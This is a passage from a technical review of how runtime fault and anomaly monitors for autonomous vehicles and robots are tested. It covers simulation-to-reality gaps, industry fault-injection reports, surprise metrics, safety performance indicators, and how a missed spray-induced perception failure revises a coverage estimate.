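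Small physical cars add real sensors and real movement at little risk. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used a 1:16-scale car as a step between simulation and full-size vehicles. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small car to compare several such steps. They drove it around indoor tracks with obstacles while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They then repeated the scenarios in three ways: in simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, which blends virtual objects into the real car's sensor data.

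One driving program located obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor, and the other was a neural network that steered from camera images. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

| Test | Real car | Simulation only | Real car with simulated sensors | Real car with mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
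| Camera network, same track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers gave the depth-sensor program the true obstacle positions, all eight runs succeeded both in simulation and on the real car, so the four real failures came from perception. A tester using only the simulator would have had no such failures to test a monitor on. With the camera network, the tester would have had five failures that did not happen in reality.

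The study made few runs. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as four failures against none in eight runs each would occur about one time in 13, and one as uneven as five against none in five runs each only about one time in 126. The study tested driving software rather than monitors, but its mixed-reality method would suit fault injection well, because a monitor would receive real images with real noise. The added objects are still rendered, so the tester would have to check for artefacts.

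Tests with full-size vehicles on closed tracks are slow and expensive, so they are usually far fewer than simulated tests. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a limited set of experiments with a physical vehicle. The physical experiments helped calibrate the simulation and confirmed that perception deteriorated as expected. For a monitor, the most informative track tests are probably clean runs and faults that it barely caught or barely missed in simulation, because small differences in the data could reverse those results.

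### The same monitor in simulation and on a robot

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 run the same monitor both in simulation and on a physical machine. The clearest example, *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026), monitors a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, instead of a vehicle. *RAPT* trains a neural network on simulated normal movements of the robot. At each step, the network estimates a likely range for every reading from the robot's body sensors. The monitor raises an alarm if one reading falls much further outside its range than it ever did in normal operation, if the readings as a whole deviate too much, or if any reading goes beyond fixed limits.

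In simulation, the researchers injected 15 kinds of fault, including sensor faults, changes to the motors and communication errors. With the threshold set so that 0.5 per cent of normal runs raised a false alarm, the monitor detected between 67 and 75 per cent of faults, depending on the task.

The researchers set new thresholds for the physical robot from three one-minute normal runs instead of reusing those from simulation. This let the monitor treat constant differences between the simulated and real robot as normal. It then caught 56 of 63 faults (89 per cent) and raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 normal runs (6.7 per cent).

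These figures do not show that the monitor works better on a real robot. The physical tests used a different mix of faults, including pushes and collisions, and the false-alarm rates were not matched. One false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 32 per cent, so it does not show that false alarms became more common. The false alarm came in a ten-minute run, which had 30,000 time steps at 50 readings a second. All the calibration runs together had 9,000, so the ten-minute run could easily have included a normal reading more extreme than any in the calibration data.

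The other detectors did much worse on the robot. Three of them caught between 25 and 29 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms in 2, 2 and 9 of the 15 normal runs. Nine in 15 is far too large an increase over the 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate used in simulation to be chance.

If a sensor is already misaligned during calibration runs on the real robot, thresholds set from those runs will count the misalignment as normal. Munn and colleagues suggest using thresholds from simulation when the aim is to find differences between the simulated and real robot. While they were setting up the real robot, their monitor flagged wrist motors with badly tuned control settings. A tester can apply both sets of thresholds to the same log. An alarm from the simulated set alone may point to a constant fault that was also present during the real calibration runs.

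### What driverless-car companies have reported

Companies describe fault injection in their safety reports, but they publish much more about their procedures than about how often their monitors work.

Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes tests of the company's self-driving trucks, first in simulation, then on closed tracks and, from June 2022, on public highways in Texas. One of two people in the truck cut off the data from a sensor, such as the front lidar. The fault management system had to detect the loss and determine how serious it was. The truck then switched on its hazard lights, slowed down and stopped on the shoulder. Aurora carried out dozens of these tests a day.

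The tests used real trucks in real traffic, so they could show whether the whole response worked, but Aurora gives no detection rate, delay or false-alarm rate. The loss of a sensor's data is also one of the easiest faults to detect. A harder test would use a lidar that keeps sending plausible data with a pedestrian missing. Muzaffar (2023), in *Capability spotlight*, explains that every component of Aurora's system constantly reports its own health. That works when a component can detect its own failure, but an object detector that has missed a pedestrian may report that it is healthy.

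Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that the perception system continually assesses the range and quality of its sensor signals so the truck can clean a dirty sensor or pull over. Most of the company's perception tests use real recorded data. On closed tracks, Aurora stages scenes that are rare on highways, such as a pedestrian lying in the road, and uses the results to make its simulations more realistic.

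*The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), written by the robotaxi company Zoox and published by CleanTechnica, describes how Zoox injects faults into its vehicle's software and hardware and tests complete vehicles on closed courses. Zoox uses the results to help estimate how many miles its fleet will drive per collision, injury and death. The fault-injection tests cover the vehicle platform, such as its sensors, computers and brakes. To test perception, Zoox stages difficult scenes on a closed course because they are hard to simulate accurately. A separate collision checker with its own perception also examines each planned path, but Zoox does not say how often the checker misses a danger.

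Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that Zoox's framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. Zoox supports its predictions with 3 million miles of driving data. By the rule of three, a kind of event that never occurred in those miles could still occur as often as once in a million miles.

Motional, another robotaxi company, replays recorded road events with new versions of its software and compares closed-course results with simulation. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) also describes using public-road miles to judge whether unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough. This checks the list of faults itself, which no number of simulated runs can do.

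### Counting what nobody anticipated

Philip Koopman's surprise metric is an explicit form of this check. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) defines a surprise as something the engineers did not know they had to design for, such as a kind of road user missing from the system's requirements. The metric is the number of such events per hour or mile. A runtime detector instead measures prediction error, which may be high when a vehicle vanishes from the object list, even if engineers planned for that, and may be absent during an event that no engineer foresaw.

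The idea comes from software reliability growth modelling, which uses the rate at which testers find bugs to estimate how many remain. Koopman does not count every safety driver takeover, because many have other causes. Engineers have to investigate each incident and leave out ordinary design mistakes. If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably continue at about that rate after launch. If none occurs in 10,000 hours, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 3,300 hours, provided conditions stay the same and people have looked properly for surprises.

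A proper check on the real system should cover near misses and odd but harmless behaviour as well as alarms. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, the test vehicle records a scene for retraining when its anomaly monitor fires, so a scene the monitor misses does not trigger a recording. A fleet that relied on such recordings would collect many examples of what its monitor can already detect. Some recordings should therefore be triggered by other events, such as hard braking, or made at random.

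### When an assumption of the safety case fails

In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Koopman and Aaron Kane define an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to revise the safety case. The miss rate of one camera, say 1 per cent, becomes an SPI only when someone works out how high it can go before the claim is false.

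An indicator differs from a runtime monitor because it may not reveal anything a single car could act on. For example, if the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that limit, and only records from the whole fleet can show whether there are too many.

Suppose the claim is that a surprise detector misses at most 10 per cent of dangerous perception failures, and engineers find 20 such failures in the fleet's logs. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, they should expect about two misses, and the chance of five or more is only 4 per cent. They could therefore reject the claim if the detector misses five or more of the 20.

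*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) lists alarms from perception monitors among the leading indicators, which are meant to warn of trouble before an accident. Counting these alarms would be a poor way to check that simulator results hold on the real system, because the count leaves out failures that raise no alarm.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can be false even though its indicator stays within the threshold. It proposes "meta-SPIs" to detect this, including one that flags any accident or other loss that no lower-level indicator warned of. An example is a collision after a silent perception failure, which shows that both the monitor and the set of indicators were inadequate.

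In *DRSPI*, Diaz and Woon (2022) propose calculating some indicators in the car, so that it can adjust its driving when a claim fails. These indicators act as runtime monitors and need the same testing.

### Turning a silent failure into a new class of fault

Suppose spray from a truck on a wet motorway hides a motorcycle from a car's camera and lidar. The perception system drops the motorcycle from the object list for four seconds, and the surprise detector raises no alarm because it treats short gaps in heavy rain as normal. The car changes lanes and narrowly misses the motorcycle. An engineer finds the case while reviewing near misses.

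The engineer can reconstruct the motorcycle's true path from the radar and from the frames before and after the gap. Replaying the log through the same software should again produce no alarm. If it does produce one, the cause of the original failure may be timing or hardware that the replay leaves out.

Next, the engineer writes a fault model in which both sensors suddenly lose one vehicle behind spray for four seconds. The new fault class should vary the spray density, how long the sensors lose the vehicle, and the speed of the vehicles. The original case also tests the simulator. If the simulated spray sets off an alarm but the real spray did not, the simulated fault is too easy to detect and needs correcting before anyone uses it to measure coverage.

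Meanwhile, the company may have to restrict the service. Ratiu and colleagues list lower speeds, limits on where the cars may drive and, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet. The engineers also have to update the safety case and its indicators.

What the failure implies for the earlier coverage estimate depends on whether the campaign had included faults of that kind:

| | Alarm in time | No alarm, or too late |
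|---|---|---|
| Kind of fault in the campaign | Agrees with the estimate | Expected occasionally; too many suggest that the simulated result did not carry over |
| Kind of fault not in the campaign | The list was incomplete, although the monitor coped | The list was incomplete, and the estimate may have been too high |

The coverage estimate of 93 per cent does not apply to the spray failure, because no fault class in the campaign included spray. Even if it did apply, a single miss would not refute it, since seven misses are expected in every 100 faults. Suppose the fleet's logs contain 40 dangerous perception failures, four of them caused by spray. Spray then accounts for about 10 per cent of dangerous failures. If new simulations show that the monitor catches 10 per cent of spray faults, and the estimate for the other classes still holds, overall coverage falls from 93 to about 85 per cent.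 With only four cases, spray's share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent, which puts overall coverage between about 73 and 91 per cent.

Even this correction may be too small, because the 40 known failures probably include too few silent ones. Engineers can estimate how many they overlook by fully labelling a random sample of all drives, including those without alarms or incidents, and counting the dangerous failures that their usual review missed.
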